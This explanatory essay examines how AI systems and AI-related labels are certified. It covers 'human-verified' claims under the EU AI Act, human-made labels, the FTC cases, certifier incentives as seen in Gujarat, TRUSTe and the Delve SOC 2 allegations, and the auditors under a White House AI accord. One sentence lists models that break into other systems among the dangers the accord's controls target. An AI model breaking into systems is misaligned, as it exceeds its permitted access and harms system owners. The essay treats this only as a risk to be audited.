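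Autischer and colleagues redesigned the model and added training data. Accuracy rose to 68.19 per cent, above the minimum of 60 per cent, and average confidence rose to 78.7 per cent. They count the higher confidence as an improvement, but the new model may be overconfident. If both figures cover the same predictions, its average confidence is about 79 per cent, but only 68 per cent of its predictions are right. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence predictions would then check too few.

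The model was right about only 45.61 per cent of faces of people aged 70 or over. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training data for this group, and they passed the system because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the weakness would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. The same test results could therefore be good enough to certify the model for an art gallery but not for a care home.

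The trial is good evidence that testing can find faults that don't show up in documents, and the assessment led to a better model. But the developers assessed their own work, and they had time for only two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness. They did not assess transparency, or the area called autonomy and control, which covers people's ability to intervene. The system met the criteria even though nobody had tested whether a viewer could find out why it had classified her face as angry, or do anything about it.

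## Labels such as "human-verified" and the law behind them

A seller can also print a phrase such as "human-verified" beside an AI system's output without using an assessor. The phrase costs nothing to print and is vague enough that the seller may believe it is true.

### Four claims in one label

Suppose a chain of clinics uses AI to write a 600-word leaflet about painkillers. The leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 8 grams, twice the usual limit of 4. An editor with no medical training skims it for 30 seconds, notices nothing wrong and clicks "publish". The clinics print "human-verified" at the bottom.

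The label could mean that a person wrote the leaflet, read it, checked its facts, or approved it and will answer for it.

| Claim | Is it true of the leaflet? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A person made it | No, AI wrote the text | Drafts and notes, although a writer could fake them |
| A person read it | Partly: at 240 words a minute, the editor had time for about 120 of the 600 words | A record of what she opened and for how long |
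| A person checked it for accuracy | No, she compared nothing with a reliable source | A list of the facts checked, the source for each, and the checker's qualifications |
| Someone approved it and answers for it | Yes, if she had the authority to publish and the clinics accept responsibility | A named person or company and a dated approval |

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A pharmacist could write the leaflet by hand and get the dose wrong, and a director could accept legal responsibility for a text she has never opened. Patients care most about the dose, but only the claim about approval is fully true of this leaflet.

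A person's word is also better evidence for some of the claims than for others. An author knows whether she wrote a text, and an editor knows whether she read it. But the editor doesn't know which errors she missed, so her word that the text is accurate is weak evidence without a seeded-error test.

### The exception for reviewed text in EU law

In the EU, a claim of human review can have a legal effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

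Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), public health is a matter of public interest, and a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. The leaflet therefore counts if the clinics put it on their website, but a chatbot's answer shown only to the patient who asked does not.

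The guidelines define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, and merely having an editorial policy do not qualify.

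The exception therefore depends on a check for accuracy and on someone taking responsibility for the text, whether or not a person wrote it. Because the clinics' editor didn't check any facts and lacked the knowledge to do so, the clinics have to disclose that AI wrote the leaflet.

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| AI-generated text | Must the deployer disclose it? |
|---|---|
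| A summary of an article, under the control of a newspaper's editor-in-chief | No |
| A public safety warning that an official approves before release | No |
| Articles that another AI system edits and a person checks only for grammar | Yes |
| A self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed | Yes |

The safety warning is the least clear of these, because the example mentions only the official's approval. The guidelines rule out cursory approval, so the official presumably has to consider whether the warning is correct, even in an emergency.

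The exception ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. Suppose a pharmacist corrects the dose and approves the leaflet, and the clinics then use AI to shorten it for phone screens. The clinics must treat the short version as AI-generated and either disclose this or have someone review it again. The rule is sensible because a summary can lose the word "not" or drop a warning about liver disease.

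Human review exempts only text from labelling. A realistic AI-generated video of a well-known doctor recommending the painkiller would be a deep fake, and the clinics would have to label it even if someone had checked it carefully. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means.

### Who can check that the review took place

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, describes how companies can show that they qualify for the exception. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and gives an overview of the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. They must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

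The code states that signatories don't have to document individual reviews, though they may record what kind of review a text had. The clinics could therefore have a good policy, a named editor and a working email address, but no record of whether anyone checked the paracetamol dose.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. For signatories to the code, the Commission expects authorities to concentrate on compliance with it. To investigate a particular leaflet, an authority would probably have to question the editor or look for time stamps in the publishing software.

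A patient can check even less. She can find out whom to contact, but the law doesn't entitle her to see evidence of the review, and no independent certifier takes part. In conformity assessment terms, the clinics make a first-party declaration, backed by the threat of a fine.

A newspaper has reasons to keep its records brief. It may publish hundreds of items a day, and detailed notes on each could be costly and might expose confidential sources. These reasons are much weaker for a leaflet that thousands of patients will use for years. The pharmacist could record each dose checked, with the date and source, in a few minutes.

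### Labels for human-made work

Many writers and artists want to show that their work was not made by AI. Labels for this purpose are a useful comparison with "human-verified" because they mostly make a single claim, about who made the work, and many are already on the market. In March 2026 BBC News found at least eight initiatives offering such labels, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal 'No AI' Logo is On* (2026). Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions of "human-made" were confusing consumers.

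The simplest labels are pictures that anyone can download. HINOKODO's *Human Made* offers a pack of icons at whatever price the user chooses and asks people to use them in good faith. VerifiedHuman, which compares itself to Fair Trade, is free to join. Its members commit to standards for their field, and it doesn't scan their work for signs of AI.

Writers' organisations ask for a more formal promise. In the United States, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors certify their own books. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a related programme in November 2026. According to the Union's *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors make a legal declaration that the text is their own intellectual creation. The Union won't advise them on whether a particular book qualifies, because only the author knows how she wrote it.

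Other schemes add outside checks. PetaPixel reports that Books By People, which certifies books for publishers and authors, vets authors and checks whether they use AI. Press Gazette, a news site about journalism, checks its articles and images for signs of AI before publication. It believes it is the first news outlet independently verified as human-made, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*. But the certificate comes from a scheme backed by Press Gazette's joint venture with Flip-Pay, so the verification may not be fully independent.

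The definitions also differ. Suppose a novelist uses AI to outline her plot and to write 5 per cent of the text. She could have used the "Not By AI" badge, which allowed less than 10 per cent AI output when Willison (2023) described it in *Not By AI*. The Canadian programme allows AI for outlining, research and brainstorming but bars AI-generated text, so she could register the book there only if she rewrote the AI-generated passages herself. The Canadian declaration covers only the text, so a picture book with AI-generated illustrations would apparently qualify.

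AI researcher Sasha Luccioni told the BBC that "AI-free" is hard to define because so many tools now include AI, and that certification should reflect a spectrum. VerifiedHuman has a five-level scale for this purpose. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. The contract may give a publisher a legal remedy against an author who lies about using AI, but it doesn't provide a label for readers.

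### How readers respond

In 2024, ten news organisations working with the journalism project Trusting News surveyed their audiences and received more than 6,000 responses. According to The Journalist's Resource, 94 per cent of respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, and 92 per cent wanted to know that a person had been involved in vetting AI-generated information. Some of the organisations recruited people through boxes on their own websites, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

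Telling readers that humans reviewed an article doesn't necessarily increase their trust. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave people AI-assisted news articles with no notice, a one-line notice about AI, or a detailed notice. The detailed notice described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers told all 40 participants to read the notices but excluded six who overlooked one, leaving 34 in the analysis.

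Readers' average trust in lifestyle articles was 9.9 out of 15 with no notice, 10.2 with a one-line notice and 9.2 with a detailed notice. Trust in political articles hardly differed between the three. Readers were willing to subscribe to the fictional news outlet in 50 per cent of sessions with no notice, 44 per cent with the one-line notice and 28 per cent with the detailed notice. This drop was statistically significant only where AI had written much of the articles. Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed notice, and some missed the assurance of human approval when they saw the one-line notice.

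The experiment was small, and everyone read the articles without notices first, so the order may have affected the results. It also didn't test the statement about human review separately, so that statement might have raised trust while the long description of the AI's work lowered it by more. The study is reasonable evidence against assuming that more disclosure means more trust, but it doesn't show that readers distrust human review.

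*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), a later paper based on the same experiment, argues that the AI Act rests on the assumption that human oversight makes disclosure unnecessary, and that readers don't share this assumption. Of the 34 readers, 24 wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. Readers also suggested a seal for responsible AI use, similar to an organic food label, and a "no AI used" label.

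Research on human-made labels shows a gap between what people say and how they judge a work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but the survey didn't observe purchases. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare randomly assigned 254 readers to be told that a short story was by a person, that it was by AI, or nothing about its author. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable readers found the story, but readers estimated that it had taken 148 minutes to write if the label named a human author and 6 minutes if it named AI.

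Other studies have found a clear penalty for AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when told that AI had made them. So the value of a human-made label probably depends on the kind of work, and some buyers may care as much about the effort as the result.

A label about origin is still not a good guide to accuracy. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports on a study of more than 1,500 Americans. Most of them believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert.

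Knowing what readers think the human did would be more useful for judging "human-verified". *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (Irfan, 2026) proposes that regulators require tests of how many people understand a label and how many are falsely reassured by it. Irfan is writing about labels that identify AI content, and notes that people may assume unlabelled content is authentic or vetted. The Article 50(4) exception adds to this problem, because a missing notice can mean that a person wrote the text, that someone reviewed it, or that the publisher broke the law.

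The same measures would work for the leaflet. A researcher could show it to 400 patients and ask which of the four claims they think the label makes. If 300 answered that someone had checked the medical facts, the label would have misled three quarters of the patients.

### A promise or a proof

The best defence of voluntary labels is that they don't claim to be proof. *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter by an author who helped set up the Canadian programme, calls the label a promise to the reader. The author has signed a legal declaration and kept years of drafts, but has no interest in a contest to prove who is human. Nearly a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch.

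The newsletter objects to people who run other writers' work through AI detectors and publicly accuse them, and says many of the targets have been emerging authors of colour. A false label on a novel usually does readers little harm, but a false accusation can seriously harm a new author, so it is reasonable to rely on a signed promise from a named author, who can lose her reputation if she lies.

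Critics reply that promises become less reliable as they become more valuable, because a label that increases sales gives dishonest sellers a reason to use it. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, makes this argument about "Human-First" music in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026). Zhu thinks that auditing every song would be unaffordable and that no detector is trustworthy enough. Zhu proposes that a body with nothing to sell maintain a definition, as the Open Source Initiative does for software, and that musicians make specific declarations to the distributors that deliver their music to streaming services. A musician who lied would then be in breach of contract. A later guest article, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), goes further and suggests independent certification.

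Zhu's argument applies to checked labels too, unless the checks are perfect. Suppose a scheme uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI-written books and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of human-written ones. If 100 of its 1,000 applicants submit AI-written books, it certifies 10 AI-written books and 882 human-written ones, so about 1 per cent of its labels are false. If the label becomes valuable and 500 of the 1,000 books are AI-written, the same detector certifies 50 AI-written books and 490 human-written ones, so about 9 per cent of the labels are false. The scheme also rejects 18 honest authors in the first case and 10 in the second.

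Relying on promises is much harder to justify for the leaflet. A patient who takes 8 grams of paracetamol a day can suffer severe liver damage, and the editor's honesty doesn't protect her from an error the editor never noticed. If the clinics want to keep a voluntary label, they should at least replace "human-verified" with a specific statement, such as "a pharmacist checked every dose against the national formulary on 3 November". The pharmacist knows whether this is true, and an inspector could repeat the check.

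### Laws against false labels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. It considers how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If most patients take "human-verified" on a clinic's page to mean that someone checked the dose, the clinic couldn't defend the label by showing that an editor had glanced at the page. A survey of how readers understand the label could therefore serve as legal evidence.

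The FTC has applied these rules to several claims about AI:

- In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.
- In January 2025 it announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities.
- In April 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised an AI detector as 98 per cent accurate when tests on general text put its accuracy at 53 per cent.

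The Workado case matters for human-made labels because a scheme that relies on a detector inherits its errors. None of the three cases concerned a claim that a person had reviewed an AI system's output, and there is no well-known precedent for one. DoNotPay comes closest, because the FTC noted that the company had not retained any lawyers, but the disputed claim was about the chatbot's ability. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with the reverse deception, telling investors that AI was completing purchases when people were completing them.

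In 2011 the FTC took action against Tested Green, which had sold more than 100 environmental certifications for $189.95 or $549.95 each. According to the FTC, the company had tested none of its customers. The FTC could easily bring a similar case against a firm that sold "human-verified" badges in the same way. The clinics' case would be harder, because a person did look at the leaflet and the dispute would be over what "verified" means.

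Trademark law provides another check. In the United States, the owner of a certification mark lets others use it to show that their goods have certain characteristics. The owner may not itself sell such goods under the mark. It must also control how others use the mark, and if it doesn't, anyone the mark harms can ask for its cancellation. The Authors Guild calls "Human Authored" a certification mark. Control means at least being able to stop misuse, but the statute doesn't specify how thoroughly the owner must check each book. EU law is more explicit and requires the owner of an EU certification mark to set out how it tests the certified characteristics and supervises the mark's use.

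These rules protect a registered name or logo. They do little to stop a company from printing the ordinary words "human-verified" in its own typeface, so a dispute over those words would usually fall under misleading advertising law.

### The EU rule on sustainability labels

EU consumer law already prohibits misleading claims, and authorities can require traders to produce evidence for factual claims. Directive (EU) 2024/825, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, goes further for sustainability labels. It prohibits traders from displaying such a label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and stakeholders about them, be open to all traders who can comply, and be able to withdraw the label. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader,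 must monitor compliance.

A similar rule for claims of human involvement would prohibit both downloadable badges and labels that rest only on an author's declaration. The clinics would have to find a scheme with published requirements for "human-verified" and let an outsider examine their reviews. They would then have a reason to keep the records that the code of practice leaves optional.

For books and music, the rule would probably be too strict. An independent check could cost more than a poet earns from a collection, so small publishers would lose a label that large ones could still afford. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the rule to claims that something was checked or verified, and to subjects such as health, finance and law where a reader could come to serious harm. Authors could then still promise, without an independent check, that they wrote their own books.

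The directive may already cover some "human-made" labels, because its definition of a sustainability label includes those that promote a product's social characteristics. HINOKODO suggests that users of its icons tell buyers they are supporting "real human beings who have dreams, passions, & bills". A court might consider that a social claim, though lawmakers were probably thinking of wages and working conditions.

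The directive regulates who checks a label but mostly lets each scheme set its own requirements. A "human-verified" scheme could meet the directive's conditions if an independent inspector confirmed that an editor had opened every leaflet. To protect patients, the scheme would also need to specify what the editor must check and what share of errors she must find.

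## Who pays the certifier and how certificates lose their meaning

The EU now requires an independent check of sustainability labels, but an independent checker may still have reasons to be lenient. In most certification schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses the certifier, pays the fee and can hire a different one next time. Buyers would prefer a strict check, but they usually have no say in the choice and can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one.

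### The incentive to pass a client

Suppose a certifier earns €8,000 a year, after costs, from each hiring tool it certifies. It finds that one tool gives false explanations too often to pass. If it refuses the certificate, the client will probably go to a rival, and the certifier will lose €24,000 over the three years that the certificate would have lasted. If it passes the tool, it keeps the money unless somebody finds out. Write *F* for the income at stake, *q* for the chance of discovery and *L* for what discovery would cost the certifier. Leniency pays when

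*F* > *qL*.

If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, only a loss of more than €2.4 million would deter the certifier. If the chance is 20 per cent, a loss of €120,000 is enough.

Standards can slip even if nobody is corrupt. Honest certifiers will read a vague requirement in slightly different ways, and companies with weak products will find the most lenient one, which then gains clients at the expense of the others. Working closely with a client may also affect an auditor's judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

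Weak companies often gain the most from a seal, because customers may trust a well-known company without one. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that people who have seen a seal on dozens of legitimate websites are likely to trust a dubious site that displays it. Edelman adds that tough rules are unlikely when an issuer earns money for every certificate and nothing for a rejection. Certifiers of management systems usually charge for the audit whatever the result, but a company that fails has little reason to hire the same certifier again.

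Several things limit leniency. A certifier with a bad reputation may lose all its clients, an accreditation body can suspend it, and people who relied on a false certificate may sue. Repeat audits also give the certifier another chance to find what it missed. But reputation limits leniency only if failures become visible, and false explanations often go unnoticed. Repeat audits don't remove the incentive to be lenient, because the same certifier normally carries them out for the same client.

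### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had most of these safeguards on paper. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each audit team had to renew its approval from the regulator every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

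The system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples at most plants. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

Together with the regulator, they ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

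- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The clearest results are for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but when the colleges repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of the readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant passes without its reading looking suspiciously low.

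| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Changed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The changes reduced this share to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

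The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties, made the largest reductions.

This is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could offset an auditor's higher pay with a bribe. Repeating the readings would also achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

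The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. A voluntary certificate for AI has no such authority behind it, so more accurate audits might lead weak companies to stop applying instead of improving their products.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise only because simple hobby pages rarely cause harm or seek a seal.

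TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion and called its process rigorous. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified.

A rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing who applied, so TRUSTe's figures and Edelman's could both be right. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 12 of them and no one else. Eight of the 88 certified sites, or 9 per cent, are then untrustworthy. If only 4 per cent of sites that never applied are untrustworthy, a visitor is safer on one of those than on a certified site.

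Edelman's comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. The seal's scope may also explain part of the gap, since a site could follow its privacy policy and still distribute unwanted software. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that RealNetworks, Microsoft and Apple kept their certification after widely criticised privacy lapses. TRUSTe officials explained that the company didn't handle cases involving software applications, an exception that a critic couldn't find on its website.

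In 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe over a simpler failure, alleging that the company had told the public it rechecked certified sites every year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. If each check would have cost more than that, the company saved money by skipping them, leaving aside its legal costs and the damage to its reputation.

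### The accusations against Delve

A dispute that became public in March 2026 concerns SOC 2, the security report that American business customers most often demand from software suppliers. An accounting firm examines a supplier's controls, such as limits on who can access customers' data, under rules set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. A Type II report assesses whether those controls worked over a period. Many companies use software to collect the evidence, and the start-up Delve sells such software.

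#### What the whistleblower alleges

The accuser is an anonymous customer who writes as DeepDelver. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), several hundred clients received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a public spreadsheet. Several clients then compared their experiences.

DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and invented security exercises, all of which they could accept with a click. Delve's software also published a page listing a client's security measures before the client had done any work, and by DeepDelver's account more than half of those measures didn't exist. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without doing their own checks.

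*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research and advisory firm IANS, describes an analysis of the leaked files. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports contained word-for-word identical auditor's conclusions, and one sentence was missing the same word in every report.

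#### Delve's denial and the state of the evidence

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS, the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what DeepDelver calls invented evidence consists of standard templates. It also denies steering customers to a few audit firms and says they can choose their own.

Templates could explain some of the analysis's findings. Auditors routinely use standard wording, so the same missing word in 259 reports shows that the reports share a draft, but not that nobody tested the controls. Templates less easily explain the allegation that somebody wrote conclusions before the period they covered had ended. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could show whether this happened.

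IANS's report of 31 March 2026 cites no finding by a court or regulator. The accountant Blake Oliver had not verified the allegations when he discussed them in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, though he found them specific enough to take seriously. Neither account establishes that Delve or the audit firms committed fraud.

#### Which controls should have caught it

If the allegations are true, the auditors were the first control to fail. Their professional rules require them to be independent of the company they examine and to reach their own conclusions. An auditor who asked for the calendar entry or attendee list behind a set of board minutes would soon have discovered that the meeting never happened.

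The next control is supervision of the auditors. Accounting firms that do this work undergo periodic peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their files. A reviewer who compared several reports could notice identical conclusions. But Oliver finds it unclear who checks reports on private companies. The AICPA oversees accreditation, state boards license individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gets involved when public companies are affected.

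Customers are the last check, but each customer normally sees only one supplier's report, which may look normal. The public pages were easier to compare. According to Oliver, DeepDelver examined 322 of them and found the same list of controls on 321.

IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own advertised controls at random and check that current evidence exists for each. A check of five from a long list would find at least one missing control about 97 per cent of the time if half of them didn't exist, and about 41 per cent of the time if one in ten didn't.

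The price could also have raised suspicion, as in Gujarat. DeepDelver's company negotiated a quote of $15,000 down to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 information-security certificate and a 200-hour security test. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the test, that would be only $30 an hour.

The dispute matters for AI certificates because they often rest on similar evidence, such as screenshots of logging code that vendors can submit for AIUC-1. The AICPA and the company behind AIUC-1 have announced a joint service that combines SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1 certification. Its quarterly technical tests would be harder to fake than meeting minutes if someone other than the vendor runs them.

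### Remedies and their costs

#### Assigned auditors

A scheme could assign each applicant a certifier at random from a list of qualified ones, so that leniency would no longer attract clients. The Gujarat experiment supports random assignment as part of a package of reforms. There is little other evidence, since in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

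Assigning certifiers would prevent companies from choosing one who knows their type of product, which matters while experienced AI auditors are scarce. If the scheme is voluntary, a company that dislikes its assigned certifier can also switch to a scheme that lets it choose, so schemes would compete on leniency instead of certifiers. Assignment therefore works best where a law or a large customer requires one particular certificate.

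#### Pooled fees

Applicants could pay into a common fund that pays the certifier the same amount whether the product passes or fails. Credit ratings provide some evidence that the source of payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

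Someone has to set the fee, and a fee that is too low encourages certifiers to skip tests. In Gujarat the central fund paid nearly twice the usual price, partly because the usual price didn't cover the work. A similar increase for AI certificates would be hardest on small vendors. Fees would also have to vary with the product, since a chatbot platform takes much longer to test than a tool that sorts CVs.

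#### Re-audits by someone else

Repeating a random sample of a certifier's tests raises *q*, the chance of discovery. If a certifier wrongly passes ten products a year and a second body has a 20 per cent chance of rechecking each one, the chance that it rechecks at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Rechecking at this rate is good at exposing a certifier that is repeatedly lenient, but it will usually miss a single wrongful pass. The second body should not be competing for clients. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were suitable because they could never be hired to audit the plants they visited.

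If a recheck costs as much as the original test, rechecking 20 per cent of products adds a fifth to the total cost of testing. A recheck can be compared with the original test more reliably for software than for chimneys, because a provider can keep the exact version that the certifier tested, whereas emissions change from day to day. Human reviewers' performance also changes from day to day, depending on the workload and who is on duty.

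#### Published reports

The Delve files looked suspicious only when somebody could compare hundreds of them. If certifiers had to publish their reports, competitors, journalists and customers could make such comparisons without waiting for a leak. Publication would also let buyers see what a certifier had left out.

Publishing a full report may reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and a certifier may write less frankly for the public than for a client. One compromise is to publish the scope, methods, results and exclusions, and deposit the full report with the accreditation body. That body could use software to look for copied conclusions at very little cost, but the software would miss invented results that someone worded differently each time.

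#### Liability

Making certifiers pay for the harm caused by false certificates raises *L*. At present, as IANS points out, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on a flawed certificate. Liability is a weaker deterrent if penalties come late. Oliver gives the example of BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the SEC eventually charged with fabricating audit documents in a case affecting more than 1,500 filings. The US audit regulator had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits it examined, but Oliver writes that the consequences were minimal for years.

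Heavy liability would make certification more expensive, because certifiers would have to buy insurance. They might also refuse unfamiliar products or word their certificates so narrowly that nobody could rely on them. Holding certifiers liable for skipping a promised test, but not for every failure of a certified product, would avoid much of this.

#### Public registers and withdrawal

Existing databases let a buyer confirm that a certificate is genuine, but they would be more useful if they also recorded refusals and withdrawals. Suppose each of five certifiers would catch a weak product 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a company that submits such a product to one after another has a 67 per cent chance of getting a certificate, and its customers won't know about any earlier refusals unless a database records them.

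A register costs little to run, but fear of a public failure could discourage honest companies from applying. Its operator could give them a few months to correct a fault before listing the refusal. No experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested whether registers improve certificates.

Withdrawing a certificate is harder to enforce because the certifier loses a paying client, so the scheme's owner or the accreditation body needs the power to withdraw it directly. Under Gujarat's rules, when an auditor lost its licence for false reporting, its reports on other plants could also become void. That rule gives companies a reason to avoid dubious auditors, but it can also penalise companies that chose one in good faith.

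### The auditors under the White House accord

Six companies are about to choose auditors with few of these protections. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the findings. The controls are meant to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A favourable report would therefore be little evidence that a bank's AI gives applicants the true reasons for a refusal.

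The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will select the auditors themselves. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

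Desai, the head of the certifier Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, another could limit the audit to a few minor risks, and both would have kept their promise. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from the stricter rules Desai wants, but the accord does leave these gaps. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

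The board committees could close part of the gap without waiting for legislation. A committee could choose the auditor itself, agree the fee before the work starts, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests. It could also publish the scope of the audit and any disagreement between the two evaluators. But its members would still be directors of the audited company, with a duty to its shareholders, so the public would have to trust them to hire an auditor who might delay a profitable release.
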